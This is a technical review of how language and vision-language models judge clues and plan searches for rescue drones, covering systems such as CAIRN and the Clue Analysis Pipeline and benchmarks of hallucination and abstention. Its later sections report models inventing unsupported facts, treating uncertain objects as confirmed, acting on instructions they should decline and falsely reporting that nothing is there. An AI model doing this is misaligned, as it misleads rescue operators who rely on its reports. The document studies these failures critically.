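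The formula works only if the detector's confidence scores are real probabilities, and they may not be. A team has to check how often detections with a score of, say, 0.3 are correct on its own images. Filtering can also affect published results. The procedure that Tsourveloudis describes removed boxes scoring below 0.35 before applying a final threshold of 0.1, so the detectors may have found some of the objects counted as missed, but with scores below 0.35.

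False detections also take time to process. If a lower threshold added 200 of them to a flight, the Clue Analysis Pipeline, which averages 12 seconds per clue, would need another 40 minutes, as long as the flight itself. Tsourveloudis suggests that many false alarms may still be acceptable in search and rescue, where missing an object is worse than raising a false alarm and people can filter the results.

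A low threshold makes more sense if the next stage receives the image, because a text-only language model cannot check labels against what the camera saw. Video can also help filter out false detections. Carion and colleagues measure how consistently SAM 3 detects each object over successive frames and suppress objects that appear too rarely. A pack that scores 0.3 in eight frames out of ten is probably more worth checking than a shadow that scores 0.5 in only one.

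### Five ways to hand over a scene

Suppose a drone finds an open black backpack on the bank of a stream. A fallen tree spans the water two metres away, and a red cap has caught on a rock just downstream. A searcher would suspect that someone tried to cross on the tree and fell in. Software could pass this scene to a language model in any of five forms, the last two of which require a vision-language model.

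| Form | The same scene | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Label list | backpack 0.83; log 0.77; hat 0.41 | Colour, condition and relationships, plus anything not on the list, such as the stream |
| Structured caption | What: black backpack. Where: stream bank, 2 m from a fallen tree. Condition: open, dry. | Whatever the caption omits, in this case the cap |
| Scene graph | backpack – on – bank; log – across – stream; hat – in – stream; hat – downstream of – log | Colour and condition, unless someone adds them, and relationships the software has no name for |
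| Cropped image | A close picture of the open pack with a little grass around it | The tree, the stream and the cap |
| Full frame | The whole bank and stream, with the pack a few pixels wide | Fine detail, if the model shrinks the image |

Designers often give the language model more than a list of labels. Ahmmad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Navigation of Cloud-Controlled Quadcopters in Confined Spaces Using Multi-Modal Perception*, built an indoor drone that sends a language model each object's class, score, tracking number and estimated position, along with a caption from a vision-language model. Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, because a bare list of numbers doesn't distinguish assumptions from measurements. For example, the software gives every bed the same dimensions from a table of typical sizes, so an object wrongly labelled as a bed also gets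 the wrong size.

Captions can preserve more of the meaning, and the Clue Analysis Pipeline also starts with one. But writing a caption means choosing what to mention. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated rescue system in which a vision-language model turns drone video into a structured record of objects. A separate language model then reads the record along with the operator's instructions. The vision-language model's prompt tells it to detect all relevant objects, so it makes the first judgement of what is relevant, apparently without being given the details of the mission. If it leaves out the cap, the language model cannot connect the backpack with a fall into the stream.

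A scene graph would keep that connection because it records the relationships between objects. Ranasinghe and colleagues' mine monitor used something similar that included measured distances between people and machines. A detector alone cannot supply these relationships, so other software has to calculate them from the objects' positions, or a vision-language model has to describe them.

In *DroneGround*, a detector finds a drone, and a vision-language model examines only that cropped part of the image to identify what the drone is carrying. Cropping works here because the cargo is attached to the drone and usually falls inside the bounding box, whereas at the stream most of the evidence is outside it.

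It is hard to measure how much information a text description loses overall. Partsey, Humennyy and colleagues (2025) tested written descriptions of three-dimensional scenes, and the best reached 50%, compared with 86.8% for people watching video. Some of that gap comes from other differences between people and language models. Descriptions of about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) worked best, which suggests that adding more detail would not be enough to close the gap.

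### Text or pictures

Giving a language model images as well as text has not always helped. In *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek (2025) built the SCOUT++ dataset by matching over 11,000 camera frames with people's instructions to a robot in disaster-response scenarios. With text alone, GPT-4 classified the instructions more accurately than conventional models. When it also received the images, it did worse and often produced vague or hallucinated answers.

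This result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 dates from 2023. The task was also to classify what a person had said. The words may have been enough for that, but much of the evidence about a backpack is in the picture.

Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to find hazards in 260 photographs of building sites (*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, 2026). They counted a claim as a hallucination if the photograph showed none of the evidence required for that hazard. The F1 score accounts for both missed hazards and false claims, and a perfect score is 1.

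| What GPT-4V received with the photograph | Hallucinated claims | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| A general question | 55.0% | 0.535 |
| Instructions to cite visible evidence | 34.2% | 0.654 |
| Safety regulations | 24.1% | 0.733 |
| A checklist of required evidence | 8.1% | 0.881 |
| Records of five similar photographs | 4.3% | 0.923 |
| Similar records and the checklist | 1.0% | 0.941 |
| The full system, which then adds regulations and writes a report | 6.1% | 0.917 |

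Visual grounding, as Orooje and colleagues call it, produced the largest gain of any single addition. Software compared the new photograph with 1,040 annotated ones and retrieved the five most similar. GPT-4V then received the new photograph and the written records of those five, including their hazards and site conditions. The added information was text, but every version of the system also received the photograph, so the study cannot show how a text-only model would have done.

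The full system hallucinated more than the version without the report-writing stage, because that stage sometimes added hazards that nothing in the photograph supported. The stage worked from the text of the confirmed hazards and the regulations. A text-based step can add false claims even when a model received the photograph at an earlier step.

The method also depends on having relevant examples. When none of the five retrieved photographs showed the right type of hazard, 26.3% of claims were hallucinations, compared with 3.8% when at least one did. The test photographs came from the same three collections as the stored ones, although the team kept pictures of the same site from appearing in both sets. A search team with few annotated aerial photographs of clues would probably have more failed retrievals. Blur also reduced the share of real hazards found, from 93.5% in clear photographs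 to 77.2% in blurred ones.

The surrounding system affected hallucination rates much more than the choice of model did. When given only a general question, four other models hallucinated between 44.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 62.3% (LLaVA-1.6) of their claims. The full system reduced those two rates to 4.8% and 11.2%.

A text-only model still has advantages. A short description can get through a weak radio link that would have trouble carrying a large image, and engineers can easily store it and run the same case again. But the model cannot tell when an object labeled "backpack" is a rock. When the link and computing power allow, a sensible compromise is to send a vision-language model a sharp crop, a wider view and the detector's text together. At the stream, the crop would show that the pack is open, the wider view would show the tree and the cap, and the text would give their positions. The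 model should also be able to reject the detector's label.

This arrangement still starts with a detection, so it misses objects that the detector doesn't report. Occasionally sending a full frame, even when the detector has found nothing, gives the vision-language model a chance to identify objects that nobody listed. The drone should take these frames from lower down or send them at full resolution, because a walking pole in an 80-metre frame shrunk to 768 pixels is less than a pixel wide.

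## Judging relevance and proposing an action

Once software has described an object, the reasoning layer must judge whether the object matters to the current search and propose what to do about it. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have built two systems that use a language model to judge clues, CAIRN and the Clue Analysis Pipeline. CAIRN uses the judgement to update the confidence it assigns to several search strategies, while the Clue Analysis Pipeline uses it to pick places to search.

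### From ten stages to four

CAIRN (Cleland-Huang et al., 2025) turns a detection into a mission action in ten stages. The drone may have to fly closer to identify the object. A language model then interprets the object using a knowledge base of 73 search-and-rescue entries, and a Bayesian model uses that interpretation to update the system's belief in five search strategies. Further rules on uncertainty, cost and outside advice determine whether the drone may act without a person.

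The later Clue Analysis Pipeline has only four stages. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage's inputs and outputs.

| Stage | What it receives | Retrieved guidance | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | One image of the clue | None | A description of what the object is, where it lies and its condition |
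| Relevance checker | The caption and a description of the missing person | Up to five entries on relevance | A rating from None to Very High, with a rationale |
| Task planner | The rating, the rationale and the terrain around the clue | Five entries on planning search tasks | A ranked list of named areas to search |
| Triager | The caption, the rating, the weather, the drones' status, the last known point and the time elapsed | Five entries on triage | One of three choices: this drone goes, the task joins a shared pool, or an operator reviews it |

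The process starts when a drone's detector, YOLO-World, picks out a possible clue. Software estimates the object's position on the ground and sends the captioner a single frame. In the paper's running example, searchers are looking for an elderly man wearing glasses, an orange sweater and blue plaid trousers, and the frame shows a pair of broken glasses.

The captioner is given none of this information about the man. That is arguably the best reason to make captioning a separate stage, because a model told what the searchers hope to find might be more likely to report it when it isn't there. Any caption loses some details, and this one mentioned the cracked lens and the rock underneath but not the shape or colour of the frames, which a relative might have recognised.

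The relevance checker compares the caption with the man's description and rates the glasses High. This rating means that the glasses could be his. It does not account for whether he could have walked to the rock, because the checker does not receive his last known point or the time since anyone saw him there.

### A path that appears from nowhere

The rationale for that rating is that the glasses match the man's description and lay beside a dirt path he may have followed. The caption mentions a rock but no path, and the description of the man doesn't mention a path either. Unless the published example leaves out part of the input, the model made up the path.

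Errors in the rationale matter because the task planner's information about the man comes from it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list only the rating, the rationale and the surrounding terrain as the planner's inputs. In the example, the planner ranked two trails first, followed by part of a lake. An invented path would be a bad reason to search a trail, although trails are often sensible places to look anyway.

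The terrain information comes from a map that the team built before the search. A neural network labelled satellite images by type of ground. Software compared these labels with US government maps and used the government data wherever it was reliable. The software then grouped neighbouring cells of the same type and divided the large groups into areas small enough for a drone to search. Each area has a name, such as "Trail-10".

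Choosing from named areas makes the planner's output easy to use, because a flight planner can look up "Trail-10" but couldn't easily locate "the path by the rocks". But the names give the model little to reason with. In one test case, a three-year-old girl was lost in Washington state and her red mittens lay in low vegetation. The location data for the mittens listed the section they were in, six adjoining sections of the same vegetation and a few areas slightly farther away, including the edge of a stream, but gave no distances or directions. A searcher would want to know how far away the stream was and whether the ground sloped towards it.

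The planner also does not receive the last known point or the elapsed time, which enter the pipeline only at the triager. This helps explain why it sometimes proposes areas the person could not have reached. The designers handle this outside the pipeline by checking proposals against a separate estimate of where the person could be.

The triager decides who should carry out the task. In the example, one drone had 30 minutes of flight left and a high-priority job, another had 10 minutes left, and a third had 35 minutes left and a medium-priority job. The triager sent the task to the shared pool, where it could compete with other jobs. This seems reasonable, since the third drone could probably take it. But the listed inputs don't include the proposed areas, so the triager appears to judge how urgent the clue is and which drones are free, rather than whether the plan is good. If it asks for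 an operator's review, the drone continues its current task while it waits.

Dividing the work like this lets engineers trace a mistake by reading the caption, the rating and the plan in turn. But only the captioner receives the picture, so the later stages cannot correct its mistakes.

### The knowledge base

A general-purpose language model's training data includes plenty about hiking but probably less about how search teams work. CAIRN's 73 short text entries supply some of that knowledge about search teams. The Clue Analysis Pipeline also uses retrieval. According to one of its entries, a clue is more likely to be relevant if it closely matches the missing person's known clothing or belongings.

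Software chooses entries by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the current case, then adds the closest ones to the prompt. Open-vocabulary detectors match boxes to phrases in a similar way. For the broken glasses, the entry about belongings is an obvious candidate. For the mittens, an entry about how small children behave near water might be more useful, if someone has written one and the software finds it.

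The main attraction is that a rescuer can correct the system by writing a sentence, without retraining the model. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest adding guidance for the campfire smoke that the pipeline dismissed. But a new entry in the knowledge base only helps if retrieval selects it. If the knowledge base holds 73 entries and the prompt has room for five, the other 68 have no influence on that decision. Adding an entry for every past mistake also makes it harder for the software to pick the right five.

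Guidance should help more when it contains facts the language model might get wrong, such as how far a seven-year-old can walk in an hour. An entry about matching belongings will not settle many difficult cases, because the model would probably make that connection without it.

### Updating belief with a red hat

After judging a clue, a system must still decide how much that clue should change a search already under way. CAIRN handles this by assigning probabilities that add up to 1 across its five search strategies. These include Region Search, which covers an area of ground, and Waterways Search, which concentrates on rivers and shorelines.

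CAIRN first calculates how strong the clue is. The designers convert grades into numbers, with High worth 0.8, Medium 0.4 and Low 0.1. The grades cover the object's relevance and two kinds of confidence. Classification confidence is about whether the system has identified the object correctly, while tactical confidence is about the tactic that the clue suggests. CAIRN takes a weighted average of relevance and confidence:

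strength = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × confidence

It then raises the probability of the strategy that the clue supports and rescales all five so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability = old probability × (1 + strength) / total

The other four strategies keep their old probabilities until the rescaling.

Suppose a drone finds a red hat in a river while searching for a boy who was wearing one. Relevance, classification confidence and tactical confidence are all 0.8, and both weights are 0.5, so the strength is also 0.8. In one of the paper's distributions, Region Search has a probability of 0.65 and Waterways Search 0.12. Applying the hat to that distribution gives:

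- Waterways Search before rescaling: 0.12 × 1.8 = 0.216
- Total: 0.216 + 0.88 = 1.096
- Waterways Search: 0.216 / 1.096 ≈ 0.20
- Region Search: 0.65 / 1.096 ≈ 0.59

Region Search is still far ahead. Waterways Search would need three separate clues as strong as the hat, all pointing to the water, to move narrowly in front.

Many searchers would probably head for the river after finding one hat. The formula changes the estimate so little because its multiplier can't exceed 2, even for a clue with perfect scores. Bayes' rule, as applied to the backpack at the trailhead, has no such limit. If searchers thought the boy going to the water would make a matching hat in the river 20 times as likely (an invented figure), a single hat would raise Waterways Search from 12% to 73%.

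CAIRN's strength score averages grades for relevance and confidence, which are different quantities, so it doesn't estimate that ratio. The designers chose the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 by judgement rather than deriving them from records of past searches. The update has the form of Bayes' rule, but its output is better read as a running score than as the probability that a strategy is right.

Caution has advantages when a language model supplies the grades. A red hat may belong to someone else, or it may have blown off and floated downstream. If the model wrongly rates somebody else's hat High, the mistake shifts Waterways Search by only eight percentage points. The result also doesn't depend much on which grade the model chooses. If it had rated the hat's relevance Medium instead of High, the strength would have been 0.6 and Waterways Search would have risen to 18% instead of 20%. A drone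 can also briefly check the river without changing the whole mission's strategy.

The formula is also limited in that clues can only support a strategy. If drones search the whole river and find nothing, Waterways Search should become less likely, but a multiplier of 1 or more cannot directly lower its likelihood. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues use a probability map that lowers an area's probability after a search there finds nothing.

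### When litter counts as evidence

Averaging relevance and confidence also gives weight to objects that have nothing to do with the missing person. Suppose the drone takes a sharp picture of a picnic cooler on the riverbank. The system is confident that it is a cooler and that it points towards the water, so confidence is 0.8. Relevance is Low, or 0.1. The strength is then:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

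That raises Waterways Search from 12% to 16.5%, more than half the effect of the boy's hat. A blurred jacket that might well be his, rated Medium for both relevance and confidence, scores only 0.40. Five coolers along the river would make Waterways Search the leading strategy.

Changing the numbers behind the grades wouldn't solve this. Even if Low were worth zero, the cooler would still score 0.40, the same as the jacket, because confidence makes up half the average. Multiplying relevance by confidence would work better, giving the cooler 0.08, the jacket 0.16 and the hat 0.64. An object would then need to be both relevant and reliably identified to have much effect.

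The other solution is to filter out irrelevant objects before they reach the formula, as the Clue Analysis Pipeline does. According to Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, a clue changes the probability map only if its relevance is Medium or higher, so a cooler rated Low would have no effect. CAIRN needs a similar filter because its formula has no step for rejecting clues.

The filter depends on the accuracy of the language model's rating. The pipeline let no irrelevant object through in the staged searches, but some of those objects were easy to dismiss, such as an old boot in the search for the three-year-old and a broken bicycle in another search for a lost child. A small red mitten that another child dropped last winter would be much harder to dismiss. It would match the girl's description, pass the filter and draw drones towards it unless the caption mentioned that it was faded or half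 buried in mud.

### Starting from what the operator wants

Some designs leave the judgement of relevance to a person. In the rescue system that Ji and colleagues built, the language model responds to what an operator says or draws on a map. If the operator asks for two drones to check a collapsed building with a red roof, the model records the task, target, priority, area and any constraints in a structured format, then writes a plan for the swarm. The operator sees a short summary and can inspect the reasoning and the code. The drones don't fly until the operator confirms the plan, and any correction becomes a constraint on the next one.

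Ten drone operators tried this system and three alternatives in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the system cut task completion time by about 64% and operators' self-rated workload by about 43%. These improvements are large, but they reflect how easily operators can get drones to do what the operators have already decided on, not whether a language model would have chosen the right building.

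Ji and colleagues also write that the final step completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution, because the drones run exactly the code the operator approved. This is true only in that the plan cannot change after approval, and an operator under pressure can still approve a bad one, particularly if the summary reads well and the mistake is in the code.

This arrangement would work for the backpack at the trailhead only if an operator had already noticed the pack and decided that it mattered. CAIRN and the Clue Analysis Pipeline are designed for cases where nobody has done this yet.

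### Ranking places and leaving the dispatch to software

The Clue Analysis Pipeline uses a language model both to choose areas and to decide how a drone should approach the task. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the language model only ranks places on a map, and conventional software sends the drones.

The simulated search covers a 7 by 7 kilometre area divided into 784 square cells. Five hikers are missing: a parent with a seven-year-old, a married couple and an experienced 22-year-old. They set out for an overlook in the northeast and were last seen at a fork in the trail. The model receives this information in ordinary sentences, along with a terrain map and retrieved guidance on how different people move. Children, for instance, walk at 0.4 to 0.7 metres per second on a trail and can cover four or five kilometres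 in total.

In each round, the model writes where each missing person has probably gone, then gives the 50 most promising cells a priority between 0 and 1. An hour after the last sighting, the child could have walked about 1.4 to 2.5 kilometres on a trail, so the model can give low priority to cells farther than that from the fork. The Clue Analysis Pipeline's planner cannot make this calculation because it doesn't receive the elapsed time.

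The optimiser discards any cell that the available drones could not reach, search and return from with energy to spare. It picks the highest-ranked remaining cells and assigns drones to them so that the longest flight is as short as possible. After the drones report back, the model ranks the cells again.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search five times with each version of the system and allowed up to 40 rounds.

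| Version | Hikers found, average of 5 | Runs that found everyone | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 3.8 |
| Drones paired with the chosen cells at random | 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 3.8 |
| No retrieved guidance | 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 9.6 |
| Model assigns the drones itself | 4.0 | 2 of 5 | 28.0 |
| No written reasoning about movement | 3.2 | 1 of 5 | 26.0 |
| Best method without a language model | 3.0 | 0 of 5 | 28.0 |

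The full system did much better than the version in which the model assigned drones directly. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that language models struggle to make scheduling decisions under constraints. They may be right, but some of the direct version's failures could come from insufficient reasoning rather than from having to assign the drones. The direct version took nine seconds per round and the full system 22, which suggests that the direct version wrote less reasoning before answering. When the team removed the written reasoning from the full system and kept the optimiser, it did even worse than the direct version, finding everyone only once. Testing a direct version with the same reasoning step would settle the question.

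Optimising which drone went to which cell helped little. With random pairing, the drones found everyone just as reliably and took only 42 seconds longer on average, in missions that lasted about 78 minutes from the last sighting. The optimiser was more useful for ensuring that drones flew only to cells they could search.

Retrieval also seems to have helped, although the evidence is one extra successful run out of five. All the runs were effectively repeats of one mission, since they used the same map, briefing and destinations and differed only in how the hikers wandered. The hikers also behaved much as the guidance would suggest. The parent and child headed for a pond, and the guidance includes the point that lost people seek water. People in real searches sometimes do things that no guidance predicts.

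### What the optimiser can and cannot fix

The model still made basic mistakes when asked for priorities instead of orders. The prompt stated that nobody could be in an impassable cell and that such cells must receive zero priority, but 26% of the full system's responses gave priority to at least one. The sample is small, since five runs averaging 3.8 rounds come to 19 responses, five of which had the error. The rate was 52% in the version where the model assigned drones itself.

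These mistakes did little harm because the optimiser ignored the impassable cells. The benefit was clearest when Zhang and colleagues tried other language models. With Qwen Plus, half of the responses included impassable cells, yet the system found all five hikers in every run. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 12.5% of responses did, but the system failed to find everyone in one run. How often a model suggested impassable cells was therefore a poor guide to how well the search went.

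An optimiser cannot correct a ranking that is feasible but wrong. Qwen Flash, the weakest model in the test, concentrated its first choices on a short stretch in the middle of the map that contained no hikers. The drones reached those cells safely and searched them efficiently. With this model, the system used all 40 rounds in every run and found an average of 1.6 of the five hikers.

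## How false and unsupported claims arise

The optimiser could not detect Qwen Flash's mistaken ranking, but engineers can spot many other errors more easily if they know where to look. A false claim can arise in the detector, the caption, the reasoning, the plan, the format of the answer or the confidence figure, with different symptoms for each.

| Where the error enters | Example | Visible symptom |
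|---|---|---|
| Detection | The detector labels a rock "backpack, 0.41", and the language model writes about a backpack as a fact | The score disappears from later text, and the label comes and goes between video frames |
| Caption | The caption adds a walking pole beside a real backpack | A second caption of the same image leaves out the pole, or a detector finds no pole there |
| Inference | The model links a pack to the missing hiker because of a name tag that nobody reported | The rationale contains a fact that is in neither the caption nor the briefing |
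| Plan | The model proposes searching "Trail-14" on a map with 12 trails | Software cannot find the place by name |
| Format | The model writes a paragraph where the next program expects a single rating | The next program reports an error or receives nothing |
| Confidence | The model rates nearly every claim "High" | Over many cases, claims rated High are right no more often than the others |

Software can catch most invented place names and malformed answers, because it can compare each name with the map and each answer with the expected structure. Cleland-Huang and colleagues found that language models often produce badly formatted output, so CAIRN detects it and either repairs it or generates a new answer. But if the repair program filled in a real clue's missing relevance rating as "Low", the clue would drop out of the search without any error message.

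A plan can also be wrong when every object in it exists. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check the actions of household robots, and had a language model write faulty examples for it. In these examples, a robot brings an apple instead of a banana, puts an item on the sofa instead of the bed, or tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. A drone plan would have the same fault as the tennis racket example if it included a close inspection of a jacket that hadn't been located. Because the language model wrote these faults on purpose, the examples don't show how common each kind is.

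Unsupported inferences take more work to find because someone has to compare the rationale with everything the model received. In the example from Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, the dirt path in the rationale for the broken glasses seems to be an unsupported inference.

Confidence is the hardest to check because you can't tell from a single case whether the ratings are reliable. If 30 of 50 claims rated High are right, and so are 30 of 50 rated Low, the rating is useless, but each one looks reasonable by itself. CAIRN uses the vision-language model's own confidence grade when the detector's confidence is low, so it relies on that grade for the images that are hardest to interpret. Stated confidence also failed as a filter for rescue predictions, as the next section explains.

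### One bicycle, two answers

Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate an unreliable inference with an AI-generated picture of a damaged blue bicycle lodged between large rocks. They told a language model that a cyclist was lost and asked whether the picture contained any signs of a missing person. The model's output described the bicycle as a strong sign.

They then added that the cyclist had been riding a red bike, and asked in two separate queries whether this bicycle was relevant. One answer was yes, because the damage suggested an accident "despite differences" from the cyclist's bike. The other was no, because the bicycle was blue and black and had thinner tyres. The model that answered yes had acknowledged the differences, so it probably perceived the bicycle correctly but gave the mismatch too little weight.

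Both answers also call the missing bike a mountain bike, although the published question describes it only as red. The answer that Cleland-Huang and colleagues mark as correct rules out the blue bicycle partly because it lacks a mountain bike's features, so its conclusion is sensible but part of its reasoning is unsupported.

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones. If a model gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs disagree is:

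P(disagreement) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five runs, an error that occurs half the time causes a disagreement in 94% of cases, and one that occurs a tenth of the time does so in 41%. An error that the model makes every time never causes a disagreement. In the bicycle case, two queries showed that the judgement of relevance was unstable, but comparing the answers would not have revealed the problem with "mountain bike", because both contained it.

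Agreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is true. Changing the input can expose some errors that repetition misses. For example, a drone can photograph the object from another side, or an engineer can reorder the list of objects in the prompt. Reordering the list reversed two of the driving monitor's answers. Asking another general-purpose model may not help much if it tends to make similar errors. Singhi and colleagues found that using an off-the-shelf model to check a robot's proposed actions brought no improvement until they trained the model on examples of mistakes.

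### Why models report things that are not there

A vision-language model generates each word from the image and all the text so far, including the question. Its learned associations between things that usually occur together help it interpret clues, but they can also outweigh what the image shows.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how expectations can outweigh weak visual evidence. Suppose a model has learned that four out of five similar campsites have a tent, so the odds of a tent are 4 to 1. A clear picture of an empty site might be 50 times as likely if there is no tent as if there is one, which would reduce the odds to 4 to 50, or about 7%. A blurry picture might be only twice as likely if there is no tent, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1, so "tent" would still be the better guess. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but the same balance between evidence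 and expectations affects their answers.

The wording of a question can contribute to false claims. "Where is the boy's red hat?" presupposes that the hat is in the picture, while "What objects are visible?" does not. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) reports that much of the work on locating described objects in images assumes the object is always present, and that vision-language models still draw a box when asked to locate an object that isn't there. To a search team, such a box would look the same as a real find. Text in the scene can also mislead a model.

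It is safer to ask the model for an open description before mentioning what the searchers hope to find, as the Clue Analysis Pipeline does. This makes the question less leading, but it doesn't remove the model's general expectations.

### Counting invented objects

Researchers have long used two measures of object hallucination, both developed for image descriptions. CHAIR, from 2018, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the scene:

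CHAIR = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

If a caption lists a backpack, a log, a stream and a tent, but the image shows no tent, the score is 25%. Listing four more real objects would halve the score to 12.5%, even though the caption would still make the same false claim about a tent. POPE, from 2023, avoids this dependence on length with yes-or-no questions about particular objects, such as "Is there a tent in the image?"

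Both measures can miss errors that matter for a robot's task. A caption that leaves out the missing person's cap gets a perfect CHAIR score if everything it mentions is in the image.

### When the task mentions missing objects

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used both measures in a controlled study of language models that plan for robots. Each model received a task, such as putting soap in the washing machine, and a written list of the objects in a simulated home. It had to produce a formal list of goals for the robot. The team created mismatches between the task and the scene in four ways, producing 2,574 prompts, and tested 12 models in two simulators.

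An adaptation of POPE for plans checks whether each object known to be absent appears in the model's output. The table shows how often such objects appeared, in percent, for some of the models in the VirtualHome simulator.

| Model | Task mentions an irrelevant, absent object | A needed object is missing | Scene uses synonyms | All needed objects are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
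| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.2 | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 5.2 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |

The larger models mostly ignored irrelevant objects but often made plans that used essential objects missing from the scene. GPT-4o's CHAIR score rose from 1.0% on the original prompts to 36.8% when all the needed objects were missing. In one example, Chakraborty and colleagues removed the soap and the washing machine from the scene. The model left the soap out of its plan but still included the washing machine. They attribute this to learned associations between objects.

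The two Gemini 2.5 Flash rows suggest that reasoning reduced hallucination when the task was still possible and increased it when necessary objects were missing. The pattern was much weaker in the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, where hallucination rates were generally lower. BEHAVIOR's tasks specify simple steps such as putting a modem under a table, while VirtualHome's include broader requests such as writing an email, which leave the model to work out more of the steps. A search mission is probably closer to the email request, because "find the missing boy" leaves nearly all of the steps open.

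Some of the counted errors are less serious than they sound. Writing "washing machine" when the list said "washer" counted as a hallucination, though it could still break robot software that looks up objects by exact name. In another example, the task included not bumping into a printer that wasn't there, and the resulting plan included not touching the printer, a goal the robot would meet automatically.

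Both measures fail to detect some mistakes in plans that contain only real objects. Asked to turn on a missing washing machine, one model turned on the shower. Another correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, then told the robot to pick up some trousers.

Correcting the model helped only partly. When the team told Gemma 2 9B which objects in its plan did not exist and asked it to revise the plan, its rate in the last column fell from 66.8% to 34.7%. General advice lowered that rate only to 60.6%. In a small test on irrelevant objects, giving vision-language models both a picture and the written list also helped. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, included the absent object in 36.7% of checks with the picture alone, 33.0% with the text alone and 24.1% with both.

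### Instructions a robot should decline

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have shown a similar weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images from robot datasets. A robot should not carry out any of them without first asking a question. Some mention an object that is not present, such as a rubber duck. Others are ambiguous, impossible or contradictory, or ask for something already done, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

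Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Across the six main models, the abstention rate averaged 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. If told to "inspect the red jacket", a search system that behaves this way might find two red jackets and choose one without mentioning the other.

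Yeke and colleagues used another language model to sort GPT 5.4's failures by type. GPT 5.4 picked one of several possible targets arbitrarily in 964 cases, treated an uncertain object as confirmed in 702, and invented a target in 430. Another 287 plans involved searching for an object that was not in view and then acting on it. Yeke and colleagues counted these plans as failures, but a rescue drone has to search for things it cannot yet see. Such a plan would be mistaken if its later steps assumed that the search had already succeeded.

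When Yeke and colleagues ran 100 of the tasks ten times each, GPT 5.4 made the most consistent decisions, but it acted on most of the instructions it should have declined. Asking such a model the same question again would often produce the same mistake. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, and Yeke and colleagues suggest it may have used the extra reasoning to construct workarounds.

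Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, an explicit policy on when to abstain raised Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding examples raised it to 93.6%. This suggests the models could recognise many of the problems but defaulted to acting. However, the test contained no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. A search team would also need to know how often the new prompt makes the robot refuse instructions it should follow.

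### False reports that nothing is there

A robot can also claim without enough evidence that something is absent. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending simulated agents to find objects in rooms of scanned buildings. Half of the instructions named an object that was not in the room, and the agent then had to look around and report "not found".

The main score is zero unless the agent reaches the right room and makes the right decision. If it does both, the score is the percentage of the room's objects that it saw, reduced if its path was much shorter or longer than a reference search. For example, an agent that decides correctly after seeing 80% of the objects but travels twice the reference distance scores 40 out of 100 for that task.

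Two agents based on language models averaged 1.0 and 1.5. A conventionally trained agent scored 4.2, and one that combined trained navigation to the room with model-guided search inside it scored 6.1. The score is strict and reaching the right room is difficult, so a 6.1 doesn't mean that 94% of the reports were false. But Su and colleagues found that the weaker agents often explored too little and stopped too early.

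Reporting "nobody here" can harm a search more than reporting a backpack that isn't there, because it moves drones away from the area. Under the search formula from the US guidance, a drone with a coverage of 0.2 has only an 18% chance of detecting a person who is there. Its report should therefore barely reduce the estimated probability that the person is in that area, however certain the wording.

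### Where current models stand

Models have become much better at simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

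The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Most of their remaining errors therefore seem to be lapses in tasks they can do, which repeated sampling has a good chance of exposing. For the same reason, one successful demonstration is poor evidence of reliability. Even at 97% accuracy, a flight with 40 flagged images would produce 1.2 errors on average, and small objects seen from the air are likely to be harder than mugs.

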